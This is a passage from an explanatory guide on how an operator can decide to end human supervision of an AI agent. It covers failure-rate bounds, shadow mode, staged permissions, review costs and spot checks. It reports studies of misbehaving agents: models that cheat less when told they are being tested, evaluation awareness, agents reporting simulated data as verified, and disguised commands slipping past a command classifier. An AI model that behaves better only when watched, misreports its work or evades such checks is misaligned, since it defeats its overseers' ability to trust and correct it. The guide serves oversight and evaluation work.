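The policy team can avoid this error by testing the winning instructions on fresh requests and reporting only those results. It should count every version it tried, including those it dropped after a few bad runs. A similar problem arises when an operator tracks many kinds of task at once. If 100 kinds each have a failure rate exactly at the tolerable limit, about 5 will pass a 95% test by luck. Taneja and Weber suggest either using a stricter test for each kind or accepting that the guarantee covers only one kind at a time.

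### Faults that reviewers miss

The calculations so far treat every clean run as free of failures, but reviewers miss some failures. If reviewers catch a share c of failures, a run appears clean with probability 1 − c × ε. The true failure rate can therefore be as high as the calculated bound divided by c.

If the policy team's reviewers caught 6 of 10 planted faults, the upper bound on the rate of wrong edits would rise from 7.2% to about 12%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 498 apparently clean runs instead of 299. With only 10 planted faults, the 95% interval for the share caught is 26% to 88%, and at the lower end the bound would be about 27%. Planting more faults may therefore improve the estimate with less work than running the agent again.

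Review can also make the agent look more reliable than it is. If a person corrects the agent halfway through a run or refuses a bad action, the run may end clean because of the person. Taneja and Weber say that their approval record measures the failure rate under review, while the operator needs the rate without review. They know of no way to work out the second rate from the record alone.

### Rates per action, per run and per year

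A failure rate needs a unit, such as a run or an edit. Suppose the agent made 3 edits in each run, or 120 in total, and none was wrong. If the edits are independent, the upper bound is 2.5% per edit. This is equivalent to the bound of 7.2% per run, because three edits at 2.5% each give a run a 7.2% chance of containing a wrong one, so counting edits adds no evidence about runs. If edits in the same run tend to go wrong together, the 120 edits provide less evidence than 120 independent ones would, and the 2.5% bound is too low.

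A low rate per action can also add up. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure, with five expected. The policy team's agent writes one brief a week, so a year has 52 runs:

| Wrong edits per run | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| 7.2%, the upper bound from 40 clean runs | 98% |
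| 1% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a wrong edit in a year is below 5%, the team needs about 3,040 clean runs. At one brief a week, that would take 58 years.

Recording how much work each run involved also helps. Pan and colleagues include this exposure in any rate and suggest measuring it in units such as task-hours or tool calls. Ten failures in a month mean little unless we know whether the agent made 50 tool calls or 50,000. Pan and colleagues add that failures in the field often come in clusters, so a quiet month followed by a bad week may not mean that the agent has changed.

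### Rare and severe failures

A wrong edit to one record is a nuisance, but an edit that wipes the whole table could destroy years of work. If the team could tolerate such a failure in only 1 run in 10,000, it would need 29,956 clean runs to show that the agent meets this standard. A trial of 40 runs has a 0.4% chance of showing a failure that rare, so 40 clean runs provide almost no information about whether it can happen.

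Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software reliability in 1993, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) note in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. That paper covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where a clean record means that the agent never succeeded at something harmful. Evaluators often divide such a task into steps, called milestones, and start the agent at each one separately. If the agent rarely passes any single step, it should almost never pass all of them, so a few dozen attempts can seem to support a very low estimate of the risk.

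How much a record of failed attempts proves depends on whether the agent has to start over after each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 evaluation in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every step of a four-step task. They calculated how many further attempts at a step an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. From the same 40 failures, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has already passed.

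The policy team's agent might be able to wipe the table only by finding an administrator's password and then using it. If the agent keeps notes between runs, it could find the password in March and use it in June. The team should treat a partial step towards a severe failure as a finding, even when the run ended well, and delete anything the agent kept from that step.

The calculation also assumes that the steps don't share a hidden cause. Suppose an agent passes each of two steps 10% of the time. If the attempts are independent, it passes both in a row 1% of the time. But if a particular misconfiguration is present in 10% of campaigns, and the agent passes both steps when it is present and fails both otherwise, it passes both 10% of the time. Testing each step separately would give a 10% pass rate in either case. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also stress that their method doesn't test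 whether an agent started at a prepared step behaves like one that reached that step by itself.

Deliberately difficult tests are better at finding severe failures than additional ordinary runs. Pan and colleagues call this accelerated testing, in which testers add adversarial inputs or inject errors to bring out rare faults sooner. If the team puts a misleading instruction in a source and the agent deletes a record, the team knows this failure is possible. If the agent doesn't delete anything, the team has covered one more case but still can't say how often ordinary work would trigger the failure.

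Taneja and Weber therefore set no threshold for 13 of the 33 kinds of action their program recognises, including destructive commands, access to passwords and keys, and changes to who may use a system. A person has to approve these actions however long the clean record is, because the record doesn't make them reversible.

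## Will the agent behave the same when nobody is watching?

After 40 clean runs, the policy team could rule out a rate of wrong edits above about 7%, but only for runs like those 40. A decision to stop supervising depends on a longer argument:

1. The agent was reliable while the team supervised it.
2. Unsupervised runs will resemble the supervised ones in every respect that affects reliability.
3. The agent will therefore be reliable without supervision.

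More clean runs strengthen the first premise but not the second. Ending supervision always removes the reviewer. The requests may also become stranger, the tasks longer and the setup different. An agent that believed the trial was a test may work differently afterwards.

### What the reviewer prevented

Suppose a reviewer had to approve each database edit before the agent made it. Over 40 runs, the reviewer approved 120 edits, all correct, and refused two, in different runs, that would have overwritten the wrong record. Without review, 2 of the 40 runs would have contained a wrong edit, so the relevant error rate for unsupervised work is about 5% of runs, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 16.9%.

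To calculate this rate, the team has to log what the agent proposed as well as what happened. For each edit, software that the agent can't change should record the old value, the proposed value and the reviewer's decision. A second person should later check the refused edits against the sources, because reviewers also refuse good ones. The team also has to log each time someone answers the agent's question, supplies a password or corrects its course, since nobody will be there to do this when the agent works unsupervised.

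Once a person steps in, even a complete log can't show how the run would have continued without them. After a reviewer refuses an edit, the agent may become more careful, or it may try another way to make the same edit. The team can therefore judge each run up to the first time a person stepped in. The run counts as a failure if that intervention was necessary. If it was unnecessary, the run shows only that the agent had made no serious error by then. This method estimates how many runs would go wrong without review, but not how much damage each would do.

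### Running the agent in parallel without effect

The team can also let the agent finish its work without help in shadow mode, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines as running an agent on real inputs while blocking outside writes and irreversible actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar stage for automatic controllers, between offline tests and a limited release. The new controller logs what it would have done while the existing one continues to act.

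For the policy team, a colleague would write the weekly brief as usual. The agent would receive the same request and work on a copy of the database that nobody else uses. Nobody would correct it or answer its questions, and a reviewer would grade the run only after it ended. The share of faulty runs would then be an estimate of the agent's failure rate without review.

This is slow with only one brief a week. The team could add requests from the past year, after removing the finished briefs from the copy, but old requests are less realistic because some of the web pages have changed.

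*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for smaller companies, calls shadow mode the plan's most important discipline. Among other problems, it can reveal corrections that employees make without anyone noticing. For example, a colleague may have always fixed an outdated department name before filing a brief, so nobody thought to mention it in the agent's instructions.

Shadow running can reveal a problem quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks an agent's output for made-up content. On its first run with real data, it raised a false alarm about star ratings, which repeat legitimately across about ten content sources. The alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the program then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. Even after those 26 days, its false-alarm rate could still be as high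 as 11% a day, and it may also be missing real faults.

Shadow mode can't test the effects that it blocks. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer service agents, in which tools that would change something returned made-up responses in the right format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took under ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls. They did not test how the real back-end systems behave, how long they take to respond, or what lasting changes or side effects the agent would cause.

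A working copy of the database is more realistic than invented responses, but the team has to decide how often to refresh it. The agent never encounters its own earlier mistakes if the copy is refreshed before every run, but without any refreshes the copy slowly stops resembling the live database. One solution is to refresh the main copy and let a second copy run for two months without a refresh, to see whether errors build up.

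### Requests the trial did not contain

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that even well-tested agents fail in production under conditions nobody anticipated during development. Unusual requests may be rare during a short trial but become more common as colleagues learn what the agent can do.

A change in the mix of requests changes the overall failure rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent produces a faulty brief for 10% of ordinary requests and 50% of unusual ones. If 5% of requests are unusual, the overall rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50%, or 12%. If 20% are unusual, it is 18%. The team can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes if it keeps separate counts for each kind of request. It can't do this for kinds of requests that never appeared in the trial, so those should go to a person.

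Tests that concentrate on hard cases have the opposite problem. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports 4,179 defects in 10,000 turns of healthcare and finance conversations, or about 42%. The researchers designed the conversations to trap the agent, and they warn against reading that figure as a failure rate for ordinary use.

In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents that led it to pause internal use of a new long-running model. It concluded that tests are most useful when their tasks match real ones in mix and length. It turned the failures into new tests, and says that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in actual use.

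### Errors that persist in long tasks

An error made early in a task can affect everything after it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. Most of the tasks involved answering questions or programming. A language model read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that led to the final failure, the point where the failure became visible, and whether anything in the record contradicted the error before that point.

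The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the places as verified.

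Wang and colleagues use a run from another research team's simulated software company to illustrate how an error persists. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An operator following the run would probably have noticed the renamed account long before the end.

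In 29 runs, an agent, tool or checking program flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one. The annotating model judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix it in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

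These results have several limits:

- Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so they can't say how often long tasks fail or whether successful runs contain as much contrary evidence.
- They have not yet measured how well the model's annotations agree with a person's. In 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model's starting point was within one step of it 59% of the time.
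- In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents changed no shared or outside system, so the study shows little about damage that spreads beyond a run.

The early start of errors does agree with the study of failed runs by Zhao, Li and colleagues.

If the policy team tried the agent only on weekly briefs of about 30 steps, the trial would be weak evidence about a 90-step annual report. Seven of the 40 runs, or 17.5%, contained a fault. If faults were equally likely at every step, a run three times as long would contain at least one 44% of the time (1 − 0.825³). The study suggests that errors are more common near the start, so 44% could be too high. It could also be too low, because a long report contains many smaller tasks, each with its own start, and a task may depend on the one before it. The team needs trial runs of the annual report to measure its fault rate.

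A check soon after the start would catch some errors before they spread. In a 30-step brief, 18% of the way through is about step 5, when the agent has probably interpreted the question and chosen its first sources. A separate model could then compare the agent's plan with the request. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have reached 74% of the errors, but they did not rerun the tasks with a judge to see how many it would prevent.

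Errors can also pass from one run to the next. If 10% of its briefs contained invented links, an unsupervised agent would file about five such briefs in a year. If it searches the same database for sources, it could later cite one of them. During the trial, the reviewers would have corrected those briefs before the agent could cite them.

### Can the agent tell that it is being tested?

A supervised trial might also mislead the team if the agent recognises it as a test and acts differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked where each came from.

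The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best. Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, and describe the result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. They did not measure whether a model changes its behaviour.

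Developers and outside testers also check whether a model mentions being tested without being asked, or whether its internal activity suggests it recognises a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 version. The newer model may not recognise fewer tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness affecting a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed.

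Recognising a test can make an agent behave better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10 to 37 percentage points in a test of whether agents respect warnings. The models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed what was being tested, but in only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

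Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect to a wrong one. The comparison with real use is approximate because the test situations did not match it exactly.

A newer model did behave differently when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

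Being watched may matter separately from being tested. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment in which ten mostly older models had to choose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. How often they followed the rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between being told that their answers might be monitored and being told that they would not be. The models chose between two answers to everyday dilemmas, and the wording of the rules varied, so the size of the gap may not carry over to work with tools.

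None of these experiments involved ordinary office tasks. According to Infobae, models notice inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. The policy team's 40 counted runs used real requests and live sources, so they gave the agent few such clues. A pilot request about a report that doesn't exist is easier to recognise as a test, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence. Real work can also look like a test. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, the models mentioned being evaluated in 5% to 24% of the real cases.

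The team could test for a large effect by running 20 requests twice, once with a line saying that a colleague will check every reference and once without it. If the agent behaved as Fable 5.2 did, it would take shortcuts in about 1 of the 20 runs with the line and 7 of the 20 without it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. Detecting smaller effects would take many more runs. The line should be the only change, because rewording the rest of the instructions can also affect the results.

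The agent's instructions should also stay the same when supervision ends. If the trial instructions say that a colleague checks every brief, removing that line later puts the agent in conditions the trial didn't test. The instructions could instead say that a colleague may check any brief, which is true during the trial and stays true afterwards if spot checks continue.

### What to repeat after a change

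An agent can also change after its trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's setup into its model, instructions, memory, tools, coordinating software and constraints. Even a minor model update can change how often an agent takes shortcuts, as it did between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and the next update could reverse that improvement.

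Lonkar proposes freezing the new version before testing it on fresh requests. The new version should improve at least one main measure by an amount set in advance, and lose no more than a set amount on any ability the operator wants to protect. It also has to pass mandatory checks, such as limits on permissions, and a high score can't make up for failing one. If the operator changes the agent in response to the results, the changed version needs another fresh set of requests.

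The team should compare each update's protected abilities with those of a fixed older version. If it instead accepts any update that does at most 3 points worse than the previous version, five updates that each lose 2 points would all pass, but together they would lose 10.

Such tests take many runs. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound that works for any score between 0 and 1. If the old and new versions did equally well in the sample, the team would need about 600 requests, each run on both versions, to show with 95% confidence that the new one is at most 10 points worse. Lonkar also allows for grading errors, which raises the number. The proposal is untested on a real agent.

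The policy team can't do 600 pairs of runs for every change, so it has to work out which runs each change could affect. A small set of saved test cases works best for faults that the team can predict. The set might include the seven requests that produced faults in the trial and 13 ordinary ones. If a change breaks 20% of similar requests, 20 cases have a 99% chance of showing at least one failure, but they could easily miss a change that breaks 5%.

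The team should repeat the whole trial if a change could affect almost any step or allow a new kind of harm. Testing on saved cases is enough if the team can say in advance which runs the change could affect and the saved cases include such runs. The table applies this rule to likely changes.

| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every choice the agent makes | The full trial, on fresh requests |
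| New agent software, or a new way of summarising long histories | What the model sees at each step | The full trial |
| Rewritten instructions | How the agent searches, cites and decides to stop | The full trial |
| One added rule, such as a ban on citing news stories in place of reports | Mainly briefs where the rule applies | Saved cases, plus fresh requests where the rule applies |
| A new search tool | Which sources the agent finds | Saved cases, plus about ten shadow runs |
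| Permission to send messages or change another set of records | Harm that the first trial couldn't reveal | A full trial of that action, with approval for each use until it ends |
| Sources on a new subject or in another language | Rates of dead links and unsupported claims | A full trial for those briefs, as a new task type |
| A renewed password or a new heading style | Whether the agent can log in, or how the brief looks | Saved cases |

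An agent can change without the team deciding to change it. An agent with a memory may accumulate notes that affect its later work, and a provider may update the model behind a product name. The team should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and run the saved cases every month with the agent's current memory. It should also replace some cases each time, because repeatedly adjusting the instructions can produce an agent that passes the saved cases but fails on others.

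Saved cases can miss problems that appear only in real conditions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the software of embodied agents, such as robots, first in isolation and then in shadow mode. Shadow mode revealed an average of 8 cases of unstable retries and 17 of drift from policy per repetition of the experiment that the isolated tests had missed. The isolated tests found most of the stalls, so each stage caught faults that the other missed. The policy team can keep the old version working while the new one handles the same requests in shadow mode.

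Lonkar also notes that returning to an earlier version of the agent can't undo irreversible actions it has already taken. If a new version makes wrong edits, restoring the old one stops further errors but leaves those edits in place. The database log should therefore record which version made each edit, so that the team can find and reverse the wrong ones.

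## What evidence should decide whether supervision ends?

The policy team found four invented links and no wrong database edits in the agent's 40 runs. Despite those counts, it should keep requiring approval for edits and stop checking links, because a wrong edit would do more harm than an invented link.

### A separate decision for each class of action

A class of action is a group of actions that can go wrong in similar ways and cause similar harm. Opening public pages is one class and editing records is another, and the policy team's agent does both in a single run. If the team made one decision about the whole agent, it would have to either approve every harmless search or let the agent edit records unsupervised.

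*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends an "autonomy ladder", where each type of action moves up one rung at a time based on its own record of proposals, approvals, corrections and outcomes. Anthropic's Claude apps already separate permissions by type of action, according to the company's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. Users can always allow, require approval for, or block each type, so the agent can read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, plan something similar for a small satellite. Operators would at first approve each action the software recommends, and later approve whole types of action in advance. So far the software has only made predictions and has not controlled the satellite.

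Separate permissions work only if each action can be classified correctly. Taneja and Weber tested this with their program, which sorts commands into classes before they run. They disguised dangerous commands in eight ways that didn't change what the commands did, and the program recognised 52% on average across the eight. It missed all three cases in which the agent downloaded a file in one step and ran it in another, because each step looks harmless alone. An agent's instructions don't reliably show which classes of command it will run. Of 144 commands that an agent ran while following published instructions, 50 belonged to a class that appeared nowhere in them. The policy team can avoid much of this problem by giving the agent an account that can't delete records or send messages, so that nobody has to recognise an attempt in time to stop it.

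### When review is worth its cost

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases how closely to monitor an agent on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the agent's design lets it do, such as keep a memory or choose its own tools. To decide whether to stop reviewing, an operator also needs an estimate of the failure rate, how uncertain that estimate is, and how likely someone would be to notice a failure in time.

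A simple rule combines most of these. Let f be the failure rate per run, L the loss from one failure, d the share of failures that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without review, failures cost f × L per run on average. Review saves the share that the reviewer catches, so it pays when:

f × d × L > c

Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs $4, and reviewers catch 60% of faults. An invented link costs $50, mostly in the time of the colleague who tries to follow it. A wrong database edit costs $5,000, because other people use the record before anyone corrects it.

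| Fault | Failure rate (f) | Share caught (d) | Loss per failure (L) | Saved per review | Worth $4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented link | 10% | 60% | $50 | $3.00 | No |
| Wrong edit, at the upper bound | 7% | 60% | $5,000 | $210.00 | Yes |
| Wrong edit, at the upper bound | 7% | 13.6% | $5,000 | $47.60 | Yes |
| Wrong edit, if rare | 0.5% | 60% | $5,000 | $15.00 | Yes |
| Wrong edit, if rare | 0.5% | 13.6% | $5,000 | $3.40 | No |

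A script should therefore check the links instead of a person. If the script costs 5 cents a brief and catches 90% of invented links, it saves $4.50 a brief. About 1% of briefs would still contain an invented link, and having a person look for those would save only another 30 cents a brief.

The database edits need human review. Forty runs without a failure are too few to assume a failure rate of zero, which would make review worthless. With the uniform prior described earlier, the average plausible failure rate is 1 in 42, or 2.4%, and review still saves about $71 a run. Review stops saving money only when the failure rate falls below 0.13%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 2,250 runs without a failure, or 43 years at one brief a week.

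The example inconsistently uses the observed rate for links and the upper bound for edits. If the rate for links were 23.7%, the upper end of its interval, reviewing them by hand would save $7.11 and be worth doing. The script is still the better choice because it is cheaper and catches more, but a team without one should keep checking links by hand until it has more runs.

The result also depends on where the work will be used. Checking links by hand is worth the cost once an invented link costs more than $67. Pan, Hong and Xie mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained nonexistent references and a made-up court quotation. A mistake like that costs far more than $50.

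### If reviewers miss most faults

The last column of the table changes when reviewers are poor at catching rare faults. The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that the paid testers refused in Anthropic's study. If the policy team's reviewers caught the same share of faults, reviewing edits would still be worthwhile at a failure rate of 7%, but not at 0.5%.

Dropping the review is a poor response, because the team would bear the full expected loss of $25 a run. It would do better to raise the share of errors that reviewers catch, for example by putting the source next to the values in each edit request. An automatic check may also do better. In Anthropic's study, the check blocked 800 of the commands that the testers had approved. If a check caught 89% of errors, as Anthropic's did, and the agent failed in 0.5% of runs, it would save about $22 a run. But Anthropic's check looks for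 dangerous commands from coding agents, so the team would need to plant errors to find out whether any program could spot a wrong rent figure.

Even when review saves more than it costs, the remaining risk may be too high. At the 7% upper bound, a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong edits still leaves an expected loss of $140 a run. If the agent's edits save the team less than that, it may be better for a person to make them.

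### Undoing a mistake in time

An operator can also reduce the loss per failure. Suppose the database keeps a full history, and restoring a record costs $50 if someone notices the mistake before anyone uses the record. If people notice 90% of wrong edits in time, the average loss per wrong edit falls from $5,000 to $545 (0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $5,000). Review still saves about $23 a run at the upper bound on the failure rate. It costs more than it saves only if people notice more than about 99% of wrong edits in time.

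The team can't rely on the agent to notice its own errors, because Wang and colleagues found that agents seldom act on evidence that contradicts them. A nightly script that compares changed records with the figures in the sources is more dependable. Restoring the agent to an earlier state can make things worse. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a restored agent repeated completed actions, including payments.

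### What the cost rule assumes

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **Review happens before the harm.** A review that comes after an edit takes effect saves only the part of the loss that someone can still prevent.
- **An average loss is a fair summary.** If 1 wrong edit in 100 wiped the whole table and cost $500,000, the average loss would roughly double, and a trial of 40 runs would almost certainly not show it. If the organisation couldn't survive the loss, the average is the wrong guide, and the agent shouldn't be able to do it.
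- **Reviewers never reject good work.** If they wrongly send back 5% of sound briefs and each costs $20 to redo, a review costs about $4.90.
- **The share caught stays constant.** People monitor a reliable system less closely, so d probably falls as f does.
- **Each review looks for one kind of fault.** A review that could find several should count the savings from all of them.

The last assumption matters for the briefs. Suppose a brief contains, on average, two references to the wrong paper, each costing $50. A reviewer who reads the sources and catches 60% of these errors saves an average of $60 per brief. Reading 20 sources might take an hour, which costs $48 at the same rate of pay, so this slower check saves more than it costs, even though looking for invented links by hand doesn't. The team should therefore use a script to check links and have the reviewer compare claims with sources.

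### Widening permission in stages

Several proposals have agents earn permission gradually. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent begins each skill by only observing. Each promotion after the first requires evidence of competence on that skill and a recorded decision by a person, so the agent can't promote itself. The agent is demoted automatically when quality falls.

Pan, Hong and Xie say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, the conditions in which it holds, and evidence. A written grant of permission could have the same parts. For the policy team's briefs, the stages might be:

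| Stage | Evidence needed to start | What people check | Grounds for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow runs on a copy | Tests show that the agent can't reach anything outside the copy | Every run, after it ends | The agent gets outside the copy |
| A person approves each brief | 10 planned shadow runs with no severe failure | Every brief, before the team files it | The agent attempts a forbidden action |
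| The agent files briefs, and scripts check its links and its claims to have read sources | 40 varied runs, a measured rate of unsupported claims, and a cost rule that no longer favours full review | Half the briefs, chosen at random | A forbidden action, a false claim that the scripts missed, or 3 faulty briefs in 10 checked |
| Spot checks | 20 checked briefs from the previous stage, at most 1 of them faulty | A quarter of the briefs, chosen at random | Any of the above, a new model or rewritten instructions |

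These numbers are only a starting point. An agent that produces a faulty brief 20% of the time has about a 7% chance of passing the 20-brief test, and one that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance. At one brief a week, the shadow runs, the 40 approved runs and the 20 half-checked runs take 90 weeks. The team could shorten this by using old requests, but for infrequent work it may take less effort to keep reviewing.

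The database edits would stay at the approval stage throughout. The team could create a separate class for small edits that are easy to reverse, such as correcting a department's name, and let that class advance based on its own record.

### How long spot checks take to reveal a problem

If the team checks a share s of runs, its chance of finding a failure in any one run is s × d × f. On average, it finds the first failure after 1 ÷ (s × d × f) runs. The table shows how many runs it takes to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, if checkers catch 60% of failures.

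| Failure rate after it worsens | Checking 1 run in 10 | Checking 1 run in 4 | Checking every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 998 runs | 398 runs | 99 runs |
| 10% | 498 runs | 199 runs | 49 runs |
| 30% | 165 runs | 66 runs | 16 runs |

If an agent writes one brief a week and a team checks a quarter of them, the team could take nearly four years to notice that the failure rate had risen to 10%. At 50 briefs a day, the team would notice within four days. Spot checks therefore work much better for frequent tasks. A clean record is also weak evidence. After a year of weekly briefs, with 13 checks that found no faults, the failure rate could still be as high as about 21%, or 34% if the checkers miss 40% of faults.

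The average number of failures up to and including the first one the team catches is 1 ÷ (s × d), where s is the share of runs checked and d is the chance that a check catches a failure. This average doesn't depend on the failure rate. If the team checks a quarter of runs and a check has a 60% chance of catching a failure, the average is about 6.7 failures. At $50 per failure, the team loses about $333 on average by the time it catches one.

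The team can use this to choose how many runs to check. If it could accept an average loss of $500 before the first catch, it would need to check 17% of runs ($50 ÷ ($500 × 0.6)). For wrong edits, the average loss would be $8,333 even if the team checked every run afterward. Spot checks can't bring that down to $500, so a person has to approve edits before they take effect.

### Returning to supervision

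Resuming supervision should take less evidence than ending it, because unnecessary review of the edits costs the team $4 a run, while unsupervised editing could cost it hundreds of dollars.

One more fault of a kind that already occurs at a low rate isn't a reason to resume supervision. If supervision resumes after three or more faulty briefs in ten, an agent with a steady 10% fault rate would trigger it in about 7% of sets of ten. An agent whose rate had risen to 30% would trigger it in 62% of sets, so the first ten checks would often miss the change. A single wrong edit or forbidden action is a reason to resume supervision, because the trial contained none.

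When a spot check finds a serious fault, the team should also review the runs it didn't check, because there have probably been several other failures by then. The team needs a way to suspend the agent's account at once, and somebody who can still write a brief without the agent. If it loses either, it may find it hard to withdraw the agent's permission to work unsupervised.

### Rules based on approvals

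Many rules count how often people approve the agent's proposals. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes a control program for agents, suggest requiring 29 clean approvals for documentation edits, 59 for ordinary shell commands and 149 for changes to business logic, though their own product uses one threshold for every class. In a test with 53 sets of published instructions, the program interrupted the agent an average of 3.2 times per set, or 0.5 times if the operator let ordinary commands through. They estimate that an operator with a 5% tolerance would have to install about 143 sets of instructions before the agent earned that permission.

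*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a practitioner's rule that an agent can be given more autonomy once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. It warns that such percentages are unreliable in small samples. Nine approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is 56% to 99.7% for the first and 82% to 95% for the second. A bigger weakness is that people may approve proposals without looking at them. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, which would pass the threshold, but testers also approved most of the dangerous commands.

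### Tests before production

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose setting a pass mark before an agent starts work. Their scale of autonomy runs from an agent that only suggests actions to one that works alone and reports afterwards. Each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher score. The result is approval, conditional approval or rejection, and it applies only to the version tested. They let the organisation choose the numbers.

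In one reported case, an agent screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. Simulated tests found the fault. A few dozen ordinary cases would reveal it only if one involved a person on the list.

Tests can also leave out rules the agent must follow. In Tuan and Sanyal's pilot, the scenarios from their best method covered only 48% of the relevant regulatory requirements, so an agent could get a perfect score and still break a requirement that wasn't tested.

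*Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes instead that an agent can work alone on a task once scripts can check all of the task's rules, and needs full supervision if scripts can check none. This is a good reason to let a script check for invented links. Relying on scripts for a whole brief is riskier, because they can check only the rules somebody thought to write down.

### Automatic approval of low-risk actions

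Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code sorts actions by risk. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project folder go ahead without a check, the edits because version control can reverse them. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to a model that decides whether the user authorised them. The model sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

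In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, the model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of overreaching actions, but that figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true share could be roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for people who skip approvals altogether, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

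The check became the default for new sessions on several Claude plans on 14 August 2026, according to Hightower (2026). He points out that if a company's written safeguards say a developer approves each action, the company no longer has that safeguard unless it changes the setting. An operator should therefore look up an agent's current defaults before writing down who approves what.

### Entrustable tasks in medical training

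Hospitals make a similar decision about trainee doctors. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch medical educator, proposed in 2005 that training programmes divide clinical work into "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient. For each activity, supervisors decide whether the trainee may only watch, act with a supervisor in the room, act with one within reach, act alone, or supervise others. A trainee can therefore work alone on one activity while still being supervised on another.

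Trainees gain independence in a way similar to giving an agent permission in stages, one class of action at a time, and the decision relies on a supervisor's judgement as well as a count of successes. But an agent, unlike a trainee, can change overnight with a model update. A trainee can also explain herself and answer for a mistake. The operator has to do that for an agent, which is a reason to want stronger evidence before letting it work alone.

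### What deployed systems do

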